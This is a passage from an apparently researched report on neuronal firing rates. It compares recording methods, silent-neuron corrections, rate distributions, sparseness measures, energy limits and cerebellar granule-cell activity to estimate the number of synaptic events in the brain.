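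O'Connor, Peron and colleagues (2010), in *Neural Activity in Barrel Cortex Underlying Vibrissa-Based Object Localization in Mice*, included silent neurons in their count. They recorded from 106 neurons in the barrel cortex, which receives signals from the whiskers, while mice used their whiskers to locate a small pole. The mice earned water by licking when the pole was in one position and had to hold back when it was in the other. Fourteen of the neurons fired less than once in two minutes, and the researchers classed these as silent.

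With the silent neurons included, the mean firing rate was 7.35 Hz and the median was 1.54 Hz. Missing every silent neuron would have raised the estimated mean by only 15%, to 8.47 Hz, but the median by 71%, to 2.63 Hz.

The means for single layers range from 3 to 12 Hz. The published table gives 2.30 Hz for layer 6, but this looks like a misprint for 3.30 Hz, which is the average of the layer's twelve active cells (mean 3.85 Hz) and two silent ones, and is also consistent with the overall mean.

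The standard deviation was 12.6 Hz, so sampling error alone would allow a true mean between about 5 and 10 Hz, even if all 106 cells were independent. They may not be independent, because they came from only three mice. One neuron firing at 60 Hz, close to the highest rate in the sample, adds 0.57 Hz to the mean, which is more than three times Lennie's estimate for the human neocortex.

*Experimental evidence for sparse firing in the neocortex* (Barth and Poulet, 2012), a review of primary sensory cortex, reports the same general pattern. Neurons in the middle and deep layers fire most. Those in the upper layers receive plenty of input, visible as voltage changes below the firing threshold, but they spike much less often, and some are silent. This input suggests that the quiet cells are not simply damaged or disconnected.

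The pattern of very active deep-layer neurons does not extend to all cortex. *Deep layer neurons in the rat medial entorhinal cortex fire sparsely* reports juxtacellular recordings from a region that links the neocortex with the hippocampus, a structure important for memory and navigation. There, 33 neurons in the upper layers had a median rate of 2.4 Hz. The 37 in the deep layers had a median of zero, and 19 of them were silent.

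| Species and area | Layers | Method | State | Cells | Mean, Hz | Median, Hz | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat, primary visual cortex | – | Electrode | Anaesthetised, video | – | 4.0 | – | AI Impacts |
| Cat, visual cortex | – | Electrode | Unanaesthetised | – | 8.9 | – | AI Impacts |
| Macaque, inferior temporal cortex | – | Electrode | Awake, video | – | 18 | – | AI Impacts |
| Macaque, inferior temporal cortex | – | Electrode | Awake, blank screen | – | 14 | – | AI Impacts |
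| Rat, auditory cortex | All | Cell-attached | Awake, before tones | 145 | 4.9 | 2.8 | Hromádka and colleagues |
| Mouse, barrel cortex | All | Cell-attached | Awake, task | 106 | 7.35 | 1.54 | O'Connor and colleagues |
| Mouse, barrel cortex | 2 and 3 | Cell-attached | Awake, task | 41 | 3.04 | 0.18 | O'Connor and colleagues |
| Mouse, barrel cortex | 4 | Cell-attached | Awake, task | 27 | 11.96 | 3.48 | O'Connor and colleagues |
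| Mouse, barrel cortex | 5 | Cell-attached | Awake, task | 24 | 11.87 | 9.13 | O'Connor and colleagues |
| Mouse, barrel cortex | 6 | Cell-attached | Awake, task | 14 | 3.30 (printed as 2.30) | 0.48 | O'Connor and colleagues |
| Rat, entorhinal cortex | 2 and 3 | Juxtacellular | Awake, exploring | 33 | – | 2.4 | *Deep layer neurons in the rat medial entorhinal cortex fire sparsely* |
| Rat, entorhinal cortex | 5 and 6 | Juxtacellular | Awake, exploring | 37 | – | 0.0 | *Deep layer neurons in the rat medial entorhinal cortex fire sparsely* |

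Other work with unbiased methods has found lower firing rates. Yassin, Benedetti and colleagues (2010), in *An embedded subnetwork of highly active neurons in the neocortex*, note that such methods show a large proportion of neocortical cells firing below 0.1 Hz, with or without a stimulus. AI Impacts quotes a 2005 study by Kerr and colleagues that found single-neuron rates below 0.1 Hz in rat cortex with both electrical and optical recording.

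O'Connor and colleagues think the higher rates in their mice probably reflect behavioural state, since the animals in earlier pipette recordings did not need the recorded neurons to perform a task. But they also found that the average rate across their neurons did not change significantly when the mice stopped performing. The mix of layers may explain part of the difference. A study confined to layers 2 and 3 of barrel cortex would have put the typical cell at 0.18 Hz, even in these mice performing a task.

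Recording with pipettes introduces other biases. Large cells have more surface to touch, so pipettes probably sample them more often than small ones. If large cells also fire faster, the measured mean is too high. Leaving out cells that never fire raises the mean too. If the rats in Hromádka and colleagues' experiment had the same share of silent cells as O'Connor and colleagues' mice, about 13%, counting the silent cells would lower the mean from 4.9 to 4.3 Hz.

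### Calcium imaging

Calcium ions flow into a neuron when it fires. Researchers can make neurons produce a protein that glows more brightly as calcium rises, and film many cells at once through a microscope. A neuron that never fires is still visible, so imaging can count all the cells in view. But a single spike may change the brightness too little to detect.

O'Connor and colleagues imaged 551 neurons in layers 2 and 3 of four other mice performing the same kind of task. Their method detected only bursts and missed any activity of fewer than three spikes in half a second. The most active cells showed about 0.12 events per second. The pipette recordings from the same layers had averaged 3.04 spikes per second.

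If a neuron fires at random moments at an average rate of 1 Hz, the chance of three or more spikes in a given half-second is about 1.4%. If detection requires that many spikes, a detectable event occurs only about every 35 seconds. At 0.18 Hz, the median for these layers, the average wait is more than an hour, so the typical neuron would look silent for an entire session even though it fires over 600 spikes an hour. Real neurons often fire in bursts, which shortens the wait, and newer indicators respond more strongly to single spikes.

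Very fast firing saturates the indicator, so further spikes do not make it glow any brighter. Ordinary microscopes can also image single cells only in the upper layers, which are the quietest part of sensory cortex. All three limitations make the cortex look less active than it is, whereas the biases of electrodes make it look more active.

*Large-scale two-photon imaging revealed super-sparse population codes in the V1 superficial layer* reports on imaging in the visual cortex of awake macaques. About 0.5% of the neurons reached half of their maximum response to a given natural image, far fewer than earlier electrode recordings in macaques had suggested. The gap could arise because electrodes favour responsive neurons or because the imaging indicator fails to register weak responses. In either case, the share of neurons that respond strongly to one image does not give the mean firing rate.

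### Why electrodes find so few neurons

An electrode should be able to pick up many more neurons than researchers usually find with one. In 2006 Shoham, O'Connor and Segev argued that most of the missing neurons are present but almost never fire. Pedreira and colleagues, who doubt that this fully explains the gap, use figures for the rat hippocampus, which has about 300,000 neurons per cubic millimetre. At that density, a sphere with a radius of 50 micrometres around an electrode holds about 157 neurons, all close enough to identify individually, but spike sorting identifies at most about six. Shoham and colleagues drew on several kinds of evidence and, in a passage quoted by AI Impacts, conservatively estimated that at least 90% of neurons are silent.

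If this is right, recorded averages need a large correction. Let f be the share of neurons that the electrode detects. Then

true mean = f × recorded rate + (1 − f) × silent cells' rate.

If the electrode detects 10% of the neurons, and those fire at 5 Hz on average while the rest fire at 0.05 Hz, the true mean is 0.1 × 5 + 0.9 × 0.05, or about 0.55 Hz. Nearly all of it comes from the detected neurons. Setting the undetected neurons' rate to zero lowers the mean only to 0.50 Hz, while doubling the share of detected neurons to 20% raises it to 1.04 Hz.

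AI Impacts makes the same correction by dividing by ten, which treats the silent cells' rate as zero. This lowers the averages from cats and macaques to between 0.3 and 1.8 Hz.

The correction is valid only if the missing neurons are quiet. If they fire at 0.5 Hz, the mean in the example is 0.95 Hz. If they fire as often as the detected neurons, the mean is 5 Hz and no correction is needed.

Pedreira and colleagues tested whether the software misses neurons that fire normally. They built 95 artificial ten-minute recordings from real spike shapes, each containing 2 to 20 nearby neurons firing at 0.1 to 2 Hz. Three experts sorted the spikes without knowing how many neurons there were. They found nearly all the neurons when there were only a few, but the number they identified correctly levelled off at 8 to 10, even when 20 were present. A different sorting program gave very similar results.

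Most errors came from merging two or more neurons into one unit. In the crowded recordings, the experts missed about 80% of neurons firing below 0.5 Hz and about 50% of the faster ones. The simulated recordings contained no overlapping spikes, so sorting real data is probably harder.

Because the number of units levels off, finding six or eight of them reveals little about how many neurons are in range, and it does not show that the average rate is ten times too high. The simulated rates were spread evenly between 0.1 and 2 Hz, with a mean of 1.05 Hz. At the miss rates for crowded recordings, the experts would have missed more than half of the neurons, but those they identified would have had a mean rate of about 1.16 Hz, only 10% above the true mean.

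Merging can raise the measured rate further, because a unit may include spikes from neighbouring neurons. Pedreira and colleagues counted a unit as correct if at least half of its spikes came from one neuron, so a unit's rate could be up to twice what its main neuron contributed.

The probe itself may also contribute to the low counts. Inserting it can kill or injure nearby cells, and its body can block signals from the neurons behind it. Missing the dead or blocked neurons requires no correction to the average firing rate, because there is no reason to think they were less active than the others before the probe was inserted. But damage could still distort the average if the surviving cells fire abnormally.

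The expected number of neurons also depends strongly on the assumed radius, because the volume of a sphere grows with the cube of its radius. Reducing the radius from 50 to 40 micrometres roughly halves the expected count. The count also depends on the density of neurons. At Lennie's figure of 40,000 neurons per cubic millimetre of human neocortex, a 50-micrometre sphere holds only about 21. An electrode that found six of them would be detecting 29%, and with the other values from the example, the corrected mean would be about 1.5 Hz. A typical electrode finds fewer than six, so the correction would often be larger.

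The pipette recordings are a more direct test because they sample cells regardless of activity. In barrel cortex, half of the neurons fired at 1.54 Hz or more, which is over 900 spikes in ten minutes and more than enough for a sorting program. Even a typical cell in layers 2 and 3 fires about 108 spikes in that time. Silence therefore cannot explain why electrodes would miss 90% of neurons in the barrel cortex of an active mouse.

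The tenfold correction would be too large here even if an electrode detected exactly the busiest tenth of the cells. O'Connor and colleagues found that this tenth fires about half of all spikes, which puts its mean rate at about 37 Hz, five times the true average. The other nine tenths would average about 4 Hz.

A tenfold correction may suit regions such as the deep entorhinal cortex, where half of the cells were silent during the recording. But it is probably too large for cortex in general, and it should not apply to cell-attached recordings, which already include most of the quiet neurons.

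### The claim that most neurons never fire

Saak Ovsepian went further in 2019, arguing that the great majority of neurons in an intact brain are "permanently silent". He suggested that many of them belong to circuits that were useful to distant ancestors but are now inactive because of inhibition. In the Discover magazine article *Silent Neurons*, Neuroskeptic objects that the experiments Ovsepian relied on used only a narrow range of stimuli. A neuron that did not respond to any of those stimuli might respond to a different one.

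Neuroskeptic illustrates this with twelve imaginary neurons. Each stimulus activates two or three, and after all the stimuli, five have still not responded. A larger set of stimuli might activate these too. Ovsepian accepts that neurons may respond only to very specific inputs, but doubts that this can explain why so many cells throughout the brain are silent. Neuroskeptic replies that the burden of proof lies with whoever claims that a cell never fires.

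One of Ovsepian's main examples does not support him. He cites Hromádka and colleagues for the finding that fewer than 10% of neurons in the rat's auditory cortex fire in response to sound. Their figure of about 10% is the share of neurons whose firing rate rose detectably within a single 50-millisecond window, and a neuron can fire several times a second without responding to a tone. About half of the neurons responded to at least one sound at some point. Every neuron in the sample fired, because Hromádka and colleagues included only cells that produced a spike.

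Short recordings can also miss neurons that are active. A neuron that fires at random with an average rate of 0.025 Hz has a 5% chance of producing no spike in two minutes, even though it would fire more than 2,000 times a day. To establish that a cell is permanently silent, researchers would have to record from it during sleep, learning and many kinds of behaviour.

Busy neurons seem to stay busier than quiet ones for some time. Yassin and colleagues used mice in which cells that have recently been very active produce a fluorescent marker, and found that the marked cells in layers 2 and 3 fired faster than their unmarked neighbours. This does not show that the unmarked cells never fire.

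### Agreement with the energy supply, and the step from rats to humans

AI Impacts regards its corrected range of 0.3 to 1.8 Hz for cats and macaques as consistent with Lennie's energy-based estimate of 0.16 Hz for the human neocortex, and estimates that the average human neuron fires at 0.1 to 2 Hz. The agreement depends heavily on dividing the recorded rates by ten, because the undivided rates are about 15 to 110 times Lennie's estimate.

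The comparison is fairer in rats, because researchers have made both pipette recordings and energy measurements in them. The two methods agree without correction. Under the updated energy budget of Howarth and colleagues, with resting potentials treated as in the older budget, a mean of 4.9 Hz implies that the cortex uses about 32 to 48 micromoles of ATP per gram per minute, and the measured range is 33 to 50. At 0.55 Hz, the same budget predicts 8 to 12. To match the measurements, processes other than signalling would then have to use several times the energy that the budget assigns to them. A mean of several hertz in the cortex of awake rats is therefore well supported, although neither method is exact. The mean of 7.35 Hz in mice would require 46 to 68 micromoles, which overlaps only with the top of the range measured in rats.

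A mean of 4.9 Hz is much harder to reconcile with the energy supply of the human neocortex. That supply could support at most about 1.3 Hz by Lennie's figures, or 3 to 4 Hz with the most generous later corrections. If the estimated energy per spike is roughly right, human neurons must fire less often than rat neurons.

How much less often is far from clear. Lennie's much lower figure of 0.16 Hz also depends on how much energy human neurons use for housekeeping and at rest, which recordings from rodents cannot show.

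Recordings from primates are of limited help. The macaque averages of 14 and 18 Hz come from one area of the temporal lobe, and from cells chosen because they respond to visual stimuli. Even if the recordings detected only 10% of neurons and the rest fired at 0.05 Hz, the mean would be about 1.4 to 1.8 Hz, which is above the limit for human cortex implied by Lennie's figures.

Researchers have recorded single neurons in people, especially in the medial temporal lobe, where electrodes can locate the source of epileptic seizures. These recordings show directly what human neurons respond to, but they cannot provide a fair average firing rate for the whole cortex. They rely on spike sorting, which tends to miss neurons that fire slowly, and doctors choose the recording sites for medical reasons. A fair average would require a survey like that of O'Connor and colleagues, which included cells from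 every layer and silent cells, but this is hardly practical in a human patient.

Some modellers now treat about 1 Hz as realistic for the neocortex. The detailed computer model in *Modeling and simulation of neocortical micro- and mesocircuitry* produced mean rates of about 1 Hz in most groups of neurons, although only 6.6% to 42.5% of the cells in a group fired at all during 50 seconds of simulated time. The layer averages were just below 1 Hz at one of the two activity settings tested, so the result depends partly on the modellers' choices and is not independent evidence for the rate.

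The paper also cites a review of recording methods which concludes that most evidence points to distributions with a long tail and a peak just below 1 Hz. The peak is the most common rate, and a long tail can put it far below the mean. Hromádka and colleagues found that rates in their rats closely followed a lognormal distribution, in which the logarithms of the rates form a bell curve. A lognormal distribution with their median of 2.8 Hz and mean of 4.9 Hz peaks at about 0.9 Hz. Using that peak as the average would make an estimate of synaptic events too low by a factor of more than five.

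## How unevenly activity is spread, and how many neurons are active at once

*The log-dynamic brain* (Buzsáki and Mizuseki, 2014) reports that the log-normal distribution of firing rates that Hromádka and colleagues found in rats, or a similar one, appears in every region of the cerebral cortex that researchers had examined. Some neurons fire at least ten thousand times as often as others. Most fire rarely, and a highly active minority may produce nearly half of all spikes in any period.

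In the mice O'Connor and colleagues recorded, the busiest tenth of neurons fired about half of the spikes, and the least active half fired less than 3%. About 44% of the neurons averaged below 1 Hz, and 11% averaged above 20 Hz. In *Logarithmically scaled, gamma distributed neuronal spiking*, Levenstein and Okun (2022) report that the slower half fired 4.1% of the spikes in the same recordings. Their figure is higher apparently because they left out the silent neurons. In mouse visual cortex, recorded with silicon probes, the slower half fired 8.7%. Part of that difference probably comes from the probes, which miss slow neurons, but regions also differ. Activity was most even in the thalamus, which relays sensory signals to the cortex, and least even in two parts of the hippocampus.

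A neuron's input is the sum of signals from thousands of others, and sums of many independent quantities tend to follow a symmetrical bell curve. In *On the Distribution of Firing Rates in Networks of Cortical Neurons* (2011), Roxin, Brunel and colleagues asked how such inputs could produce lopsided firing rates. Levenstein and Okun favour the explanation that most cortical neurons are just below their firing threshold, where a small increase in input raises the rate more than proportionally. Neurons with slightly more input than average then fire far more often than average.

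The most active neurons are largely the same from one situation to the next. Buzsáki and Mizuseki show that the rates of individual hippocampal neurons in rats remain correlated between sleep and exploration, and between familiar and new mazes. *Brain state transitions primarily impact spontaneous rate slow firing neurons* reports that when the brain's state changes, the rates of fast-firing neurons change little in proportion to their usual level, while those of slow-firing neurons change much more. The population's mean rate depends mainly on the fast neurons, so it should be steadier than the rate of a typical cell.

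### Mean and median

If rates are log-normal and σ is the standard deviation of their natural logarithms, then

mean = median × exp(σ²/2).

The mean is 1.6 times the median when σ = 1 and 7.4 times the median when σ = 2. With σ = 2, a population with a median of 0.1 Hz has a mean of 0.74 Hz. The typical neuron in it fires once every ten seconds, but an estimate of synaptic events has to use the mean.

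A σ of 2 is high but realistic. The mean and median that Hromádka and colleagues measured imply a σ of about 1.1. The same calculation gives about 1.95 for layers 2 and 3 in O'Connor and colleagues' mice, even excluding the silent neurons.

The average of a small sample can be far from the true mean of such a population. When σ is 2, half of all spikes come from the busiest 2.3% of neurons, which in this example fire faster than about 5.5 Hz. A random sample of 30 neurons has an even chance of including none of them, and its average will then usually be well below the true mean of 0.74 Hz. A sample that includes a very fast neuron can instead overestimate the mean. Even with 100 neurons, the standard error is 73% of the true mean, and reducing it to 10% would take about 5,400 neurons.

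The formula is also risky because real rates are only roughly log-normal. Levenstein and Okun found more very slow neurons than a log-normal curve predicts, and got a better fit with a gamma distribution, which is also lopsided. An earlier comparison of the two curves on eight sets of recordings was split almost evenly.

The choice of curve can greatly change the estimated mean rate. The gamma curve that Levenstein and Okun fitted to O'Connor and colleagues' non-silent neurons has a mean of 8.5 Hz, the same as the measured average. A log-normal curve whose logarithms have the same mean and standard deviation as the gamma curve's would have a mean of about 80 Hz. The many slow neurons increase that standard deviation, and because the log-normal curve is symmetrical on a logarithmic scale, it then implies very fast neurons that do not exist. Averaging the individual rates, when they are available,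 avoids this problem.

Often only a summary of the firing rates is available, as with recordings from people. *MTL neurons phase-lock to human hippocampal theta* reports on 1,854 units from patients with implanted electrodes who were navigating a virtual environment. The median rate was 2.0 Hz overall and 1.6 Hz in the hippocampus, where the middle half of the units fired at 0.6 to 4.7 Hz. A log-normal distribution fitted to the hippocampal median and spread has a mean of about 5 Hz, while a gamma distribution has a mean of about 3 Hz. Both means are probably too high for the hippocampus as a whole, because some units combined the spikes of several neurons and electrodes tend to miss neurons that rarely fire.

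### The active fraction depends on the window

The active fraction is the share of neurons that fire above a stated threshold within a stated time window. The number means little without both. If every neuron fires at random moments at an average of 0.16 Hz, Lennie's energy-based estimate for the human neocortex, the share that fires at least once is 1 − exp(−0.16 × window in seconds). The table compares this share with that of a population whose firing rates are log-normally distributed, with the same mean and a σ of 2.

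| Window | Firing at least once, equal rates | Firing at least once, log-normal rates |
|---|---|---|
| 10 milliseconds | 0.16% | 0.15% |
| 200 milliseconds | 3.1% | 2.5% |
| 1 second | 15% | 9% |
| 1 minute | Nearly 100% | 63% |

The neurons produce the same number of spikes per second in every entry of this table. The same cortex could correctly be described as 0.16% active or almost entirely active, depending on the length of the time window. Uneven rates lower the fraction of neurons counted as active in long windows because busy neurons fire repeatedly while many others have not yet fired.

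Raising the threshold for counting a neuron as active has a similarly large effect. If the threshold is ten spikes in 200 milliseconds, at most 0.32% of neurons can be active at a mean rate of 0.16 Hz, a tenth of the maximum when one spike is enough.

Even with a fixed definition of "active", the fraction of neurons that are active varies from moment to moment. Buzsáki and Mizuseki show recordings of 75 neurons from the rat hippocampus during ripples, which are brief bursts of synchronised activity. Seven neurons (9%) fired in one ripple and twelve (16%) in another. Over many ripples, the fraction followed a log-normal distribution, so no single value describes a typical ripple well.

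### Population sparseness and lifetime sparseness

"Sparse" can describe a population in which few neurons respond at a given moment, which researchers call population sparseness, or a neuron that responds on few occasions, which they call lifetime sparseness. A population can have either without the other.

Imagine four neurons and four pictures. If each picture activates a different neuron, activity is sparse in both senses, because only one neuron is active at a time and each neuron responds to only one picture. If one neuron responds to all four pictures and the others never respond, only a quarter of the population is active at any time, but the active neuron is not selective. If all four neurons respond to the same picture and to nothing else, each neuron is highly selective, but the whole population is active while that picture is visible. Each case has four responses in total, so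 all three produce the same number of synaptic events if the neurons have equal numbers of synapses.

A common measure, which Alessandro Treves and Edmund Rolls introduced, avoids the need for a threshold:

a = (mean rate)² ÷ mean of the squared rates.

Population sparseness takes the averages over all neurons during one stimulus or period, while lifetime sparseness takes them over one neuron's responses to different stimuli. If k out of N neurons fire at the same rate and the rest are silent, a equals k/N, so it works like an active fraction, and a low value means sparse activity. Some papers instead use 1 − a or a rescaled version, for which a high value means sparse activity.

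If nine neurons fire at 0.1 Hz and one fires at 10 Hz, their mean rate is 1.09 Hz, and its square is 1.19. The mean of the squared rates is 10.01, so a, the ratio of the two, is 0.12, only slightly more than if the other nine were silent. O'Connor and colleagues' means and standard deviations give a value of about 0.26 for all their neurons, 0.15 for layers 2 and 3, and 0.42 for layer 5. These values are based on rates averaged over whole recordings. Activity would usually look sparser over shorter windows, because fewer neurons would have had time to fire.

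Other studies use the Gini index, which economists use to measure income inequality. *Adult-born dentate granule cells promote hippocampal population sparsity* applies it to the number of spikes each neuron fires within 100 milliseconds. The index is 0 when all neurons fire equally and approaches 1 when one neuron in a large population fires all the spikes. It is 0.82 for the ten neurons above. Neither measure shows how many spikes there are, since doubling every rate leaves both unchanged.

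### How many neurons the energy supply can keep active

Lennie used his mean rate to calculate a limit on how many neurons can be strongly active at once. Neurons in monkeys performing a task can briefly fire at up to 100 Hz, and Lennie took ten spikes in 200 milliseconds, or 50 Hz, as a strong signal. Dividing the mean rate of 0.16 Hz by 50 Hz gives a limit of one neuron in 312. This assumes that all other neurons are silent. Any background firing uses the same energy supply and reduces the number that can be strongly active.

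The limit on how many neurons can be active at once rises with the estimated mean rate. With the lenient assumptions that raised Lennie's estimate to 0.94 Hz, about one neuron in 53 could fire at 50 Hz.

One region can exceed the average if others stay below it. Brain scans show that glucose consumption in the visual cortex rises by about 50% when a person goes from darkness or closed eyes to a rich, flickering image. Lennie calculated that if the neurons were silent beforehand, the extra energy would support an average of 0.80 Hz, or one neuron in 63 firing at 50 Hz. If they were already firing at 3 Hz, it would support another 2 Hz, or one neuron in 25 firing at 50 Hz. He considered one in 63 more likely, because the 3 Hz figure came from unpublished recordings in lightly anaesthetised macaques that he thought over-represented active cells. Sensory areas are among the largest consumers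 of energy in the cortex, so he doubted that a larger fraction of neurons is ever strongly active in any other region.

### Energy-efficient codes

Some theorists have asked what fraction would make the best use of energy. Levy and Baxter's *Energy-efficient neural codes* (1996) compares the information that a population can carry with the energy it needs. A simple version of the argument treats each neuron as either active or silent during a short window. If a fraction f of the neurons is active, each neuron can convey at most

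−f log₂ f − (1 − f) log₂(1 − f) bits.

This is highest when half the neurons are active, because each neuron's state is then hardest to predict. But if an active neuron uses r times as much energy as a silent one, the average energy per neuron is proportional to 1 − f + r × f. The information per unit of energy is greatest when

f = (1 − f)^r.

If an active neuron uses no more energy than a resting one (r = 1), the best fraction of neurons to have active at once is 50%. The best fraction falls to 16% if an active neuron uses 10 times as much energy (r = 10), and to 3.3% if it uses 100 times as much (r = 100). Lennie estimates that ten spikes in 200 milliseconds use a little over 100 times as much energy as maintaining the resting potential for that long, so he puts the optimum at about 3%.

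A second method is to take the number of things a group of neurons has to represent and find the group that can do so using the least energy. Attwell and Laughlin concluded in their study of rodents that an efficient code would have at most 15% of neurons active at once. Lennie estimated that 1% to 4% would be active in a group of human neurons that represents 100 to 1,000 things.

A small calculation reproduces this range. Suppose each neuron uses one unit of energy at rest and another 100 when it is active. Representing 100 things with 100 neurons, one active at a time, uses 200 units. Fifteen neurons with two active at a time can form 105 different pairs, which is also enough, but they use 215 units. The best active fraction is therefore 1%. For 1,000 things, one neuron for each would use 1,100 units, whereas 46 neurons with two active at a time can form 1,035 pairs and use only 246 units.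 The best active fraction is then about 4%.

Different codes often use such similar amounts of energy that the most efficient one is a weak guide to what the brain does. In Attwell and Laughlin's rodent energy budget, a neuron firing at 50 Hz uses about 80 times as much energy as one at rest. At that ratio, representing 100 things takes 176 units of energy with 15 neurons, two of them active, and slightly more, 181, with 100 neurons, one of them active. A modest change in the ratio thus moves the most efficient active fraction from 1% to 13%, although the saving is only about 3%.

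The optimum also depends on what the theorist chooses to maximise. These calculations leave out noise and the need to keep working when cells die. A code that allowed for either might use more neurons. Natural selection also may not have reached the optimum.

The whole human cortex could not adopt Lennie's optimum at once. If 3% of its neurons fired at 50 Hz, the mean rate would be 1.5 Hz, about nine times what he thinks the energy supply can support. He concludes that less than 10% of the cortex could work this way at any one time, and suggests that this is one reason people can attend to only a few things at once.

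### Measured fractions and the argument about sparse coding

Published measurements of the active fraction range from below 1% to about half, largely because researchers count different things:

| Animal and area | What counts as active | Share of neurons | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Macaque, visual cortex, upper layers | At least half of the neuron's maximum response to a given natural image | About 0.5% | *Large-scale two-photon imaging revealed super-sparse population codes in the V1 superficial layer* |
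| Rat, auditory cortex | Detectable rise in rate within a 50-millisecond window | About 10% | Hromádka and colleagues |
| Rat, hippocampus | Firing during a ripple | 9% and 16% in two events | Buzsáki and Mizuseki |
| Rat, barrel cortex, layers 2 and 3 | Response to one stimulation of a whisker | About 20% on average | Kerr and colleagues |
| Mouse, barrel cortex, all layers | Activity that distinguishes the position of an object | Nearly half | O'Connor and colleagues |

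The figure for rat barrel cortex comes from *Spatial Organization of Neuronal Population Responses in Layer 2/3* (Kerr, de Kock and colleagues, 2007), which used calcium imaging sensitive enough to detect single spikes. Without stimulation, the neurons fired at 0.25 Hz. When the experimenters moved a whisker, each neuron's chance of responding ranged from 0 to 0.5 and averaged about 0.2. So about a fifth of the neurons in a population can respond to one event even if their mean firing rate is low, as long as such events are not too frequent.

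Waydo and colleagues concluded in 2006 that neurons in the human medial temporal lobe respond to only a small fraction of the people and objects a person might see. This describes how selective the responses are, not how rarely the neurons fire. *MTL neurons phase-lock to human hippocampal theta* reports a median firing rate of 2.0 Hz for neurons mostly from the same part of the brain, so a cell can respond strongly to very few pictures and still fire several thousand times an hour.

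Many neuroscientists regard sparse coding, in which a small share of neurons represents each thing, as a general principle of the brain. It saves energy and makes it easier to store many memories without confusing them. Spanne and Jörntell questioned this view in 2015, arguing that sparse codes are worse at generalisation, which means applying what was learned in one situation to similar ones. If two similar situations activate different neurons, learning about one does little to help with the other.

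O'Connor and colleagues' results are also evidence against very sparse coding in at least one area. The position of the pole affected the firing of about 63% of neurons in layer 4 and 79% in layer 5. The researchers estimated that the mouse could base its decision on about 13,000 spikes from each activated column, the patch of cortex that serves one whisker. They call the code highly redundant because many neurons carry the same information. But half of the spikes came from a tenth of the neurons, so activity can be very uneven without the code being sparse.

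Buzsáki and Mizuseki take a position between these views. In experiments that use brain activity to control a device, 10% to 20% of the neurons related to a task can predict the position of a limb or the force of a grip with 60% to 80% accuracy. Adding the rest improves the prediction by only 10% to 15%. They suggest that the fast-firing minority provides a quick and adequate answer in most situations, but that accurate performance also needs the slow-firing majority. They describe parts of this account as speculative.

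### Counting sparseness twice

None of these disagreements changes the number of synaptic events once the population mean firing rate is fixed. That mean already includes silent neurons, so also multiplying it by the fraction of neurons that are active counts sparseness twice.

With 1e14 synapses and a mean rate of 0.16 Hz, the total is 1.6e13 synaptic events per second. Lennie's active fraction of 1/312 gives the same total if it is combined with the firing rate of the active neurons (1e14 synapses × 1/312 × 50 Hz). Multiplying the number of synapses by both the mean rate and the active fraction gives 5e10, which is too low by a factor of 312.

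The calculation needs an active fraction only when the rate describes the active neurons alone, so rates from energy budgets, which average over all neurons, never need one. The fraction and the rate must also use the same time window and the same threshold for counting a neuron as active. At a mean of 0.16 Hz, about 15% of randomly firing neurons fire at least once in a second. Multiplying that 15% by the 50 Hz of Lennie's strongly active neurons would give a mean of 7.4 Hz, which is 46 times too high. The matching rate is 1.08 Hz, because neurons that fire in a given second average 1.08 spikes, and 15% of that is about 0.16 Hz.

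Uneven activity can still affect the number of synaptic events if busy neurons have more outgoing synapses than quiet ones. Buzsáki and Mizuseki note that thick axons tend to have larger branching endings and usually belong to neurons with high firing rates, which suggests that busy neurons do have more synapses. If the busiest tenth of neurons fired half of all spikes and had twice as many outgoing synapses per cell as the rest, the number of synaptic events would be about 36% higher than total synapses multiplied by the mean firing rate.

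## From cortical rates to a whole-brain average

The energy budgets and most of the recordings described so far concern the cerebral cortex, which holds a minority of the brain's neurons. Martins, Erlhagen and Freitas (2012), in *Non-Destructive Whole-Brain Monitoring Using Nanorobots*, cite counts of 69 billion neurons in the cerebellum (80% of the total), 16 billion in the cerebral cortex and fewer than 1 billion in the rest of the brain. But a typical cerebellar neuron has far fewer synapses than a cortical one, so an average over all synapses mostly reflects the cortex.

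The exact number of synaptic events is a sum over cell types:

synaptic events per second = Σ (neurons of type i × outgoing synapses per neuron × rate).

Dividing this sum by the total number of synapses gives the synapse-weighted mean rate, which is the rate that belongs in the basic formula.

The neocortex has about 164 trillion synapses by direct count. Martins and colleagues found no published count for the human cerebellum, so they estimated one from rat data. Multiplying the density of synapses in the rat cerebellum by the volume of the human cerebellar cortex gives 18 to 36 trillion. Multiplying the highest reported ratio of synapses to neurons in the rat cerebellum, 707, by the number of neurons in the human cerebellum gives 44 to 54 trillion. They settled on 33.5 trillion, or about 485 per neuron, compared with roughly 8,600 in the neocortex.

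On these figures, the neocortex has 83% of the two regions' synapses and the cerebellum 17%. Raising every cortical neuron's firing rate by 1 Hz would therefore raise the synapse-weighted mean by 0.83 Hz, while the same increase in every cerebellar neuron would raise it by 0.17 Hz.

### Granule cells

Nearly all cerebellar neurons are tiny granule cells. Each receives signals from only about four mossy fibres, the axons that bring most of the input to the cerebellum, and sends spikes to Purkinje cells, the output neurons of the cerebellar cortex. In the classical theory, associated with David Marr, James Albus and Masao Ito, each granule cell fires only in response to one particular combination of inputs. Different situations then activate different granule cells, so Purkinje cells can learn many responses without confusing them. According to the review *Prediction signals in the cerebellum*,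 researchers also thought that inhibition kept granule cells from firing often.

For *Synaptic representation of locomotion in single cerebellar granule cells* (2015), Powell, Mathy and colleagues made whole-cell recordings from awake mice on a treadmill. While the mice sat quietly, 27 granule cells fired at an average of 0.12 Hz, and 62% did not fire at all. The researchers kept recording from seven cells while the mice walked, and the average rate of these cells rose from 0.09 to 5.3 Hz.

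In the granule cells whose input the researchers measured, walking roughly doubled the rate of synaptic currents, from 78 to 144 per second, so a modest increase in input seems to cause a very large increase in output. One reason is that neurotransmitter builds up around the synapses when signals arrive quickly, which adds a slow current to the brief ones. In a computer model of a granule cell, the brief currents alone caused about 1 spike per second and the slow current alone caused 2.7, but together they caused 9.3.

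The rate during walking is very uncertain. The standard deviation was 5 Hz across only seven cells, so the true mean could be between about 1 and 10 Hz. All the cells came from one lobule of the cerebellum, and other parts may be quieter while a mouse walks. The average also depends on how much time an animal spends moving. If granule cells fired at 5.3 Hz for a tenth of the time and at 0.12 Hz otherwise, they would average 0.64 Hz.

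Calcium imaging can follow many granule cells at once, and the results have not fitted the classical theory well. *Recent advances in understanding the mechanisms of cerebellar granule cell development* reviews work by three laboratories on mice and zebrafish, which found that large groups of granule cells were active together when the animals responded to a stimulus or performed a task such as licking or pressing a lever. Sylvester, Lee and colleagues (2017) imaged zebrafish during eye movements that track a moving scene, and also found that a significant fraction of the cells responded at any given time (*Population-scale organization of cerebellar granule neuron signaling during a visuomotor behavior*).

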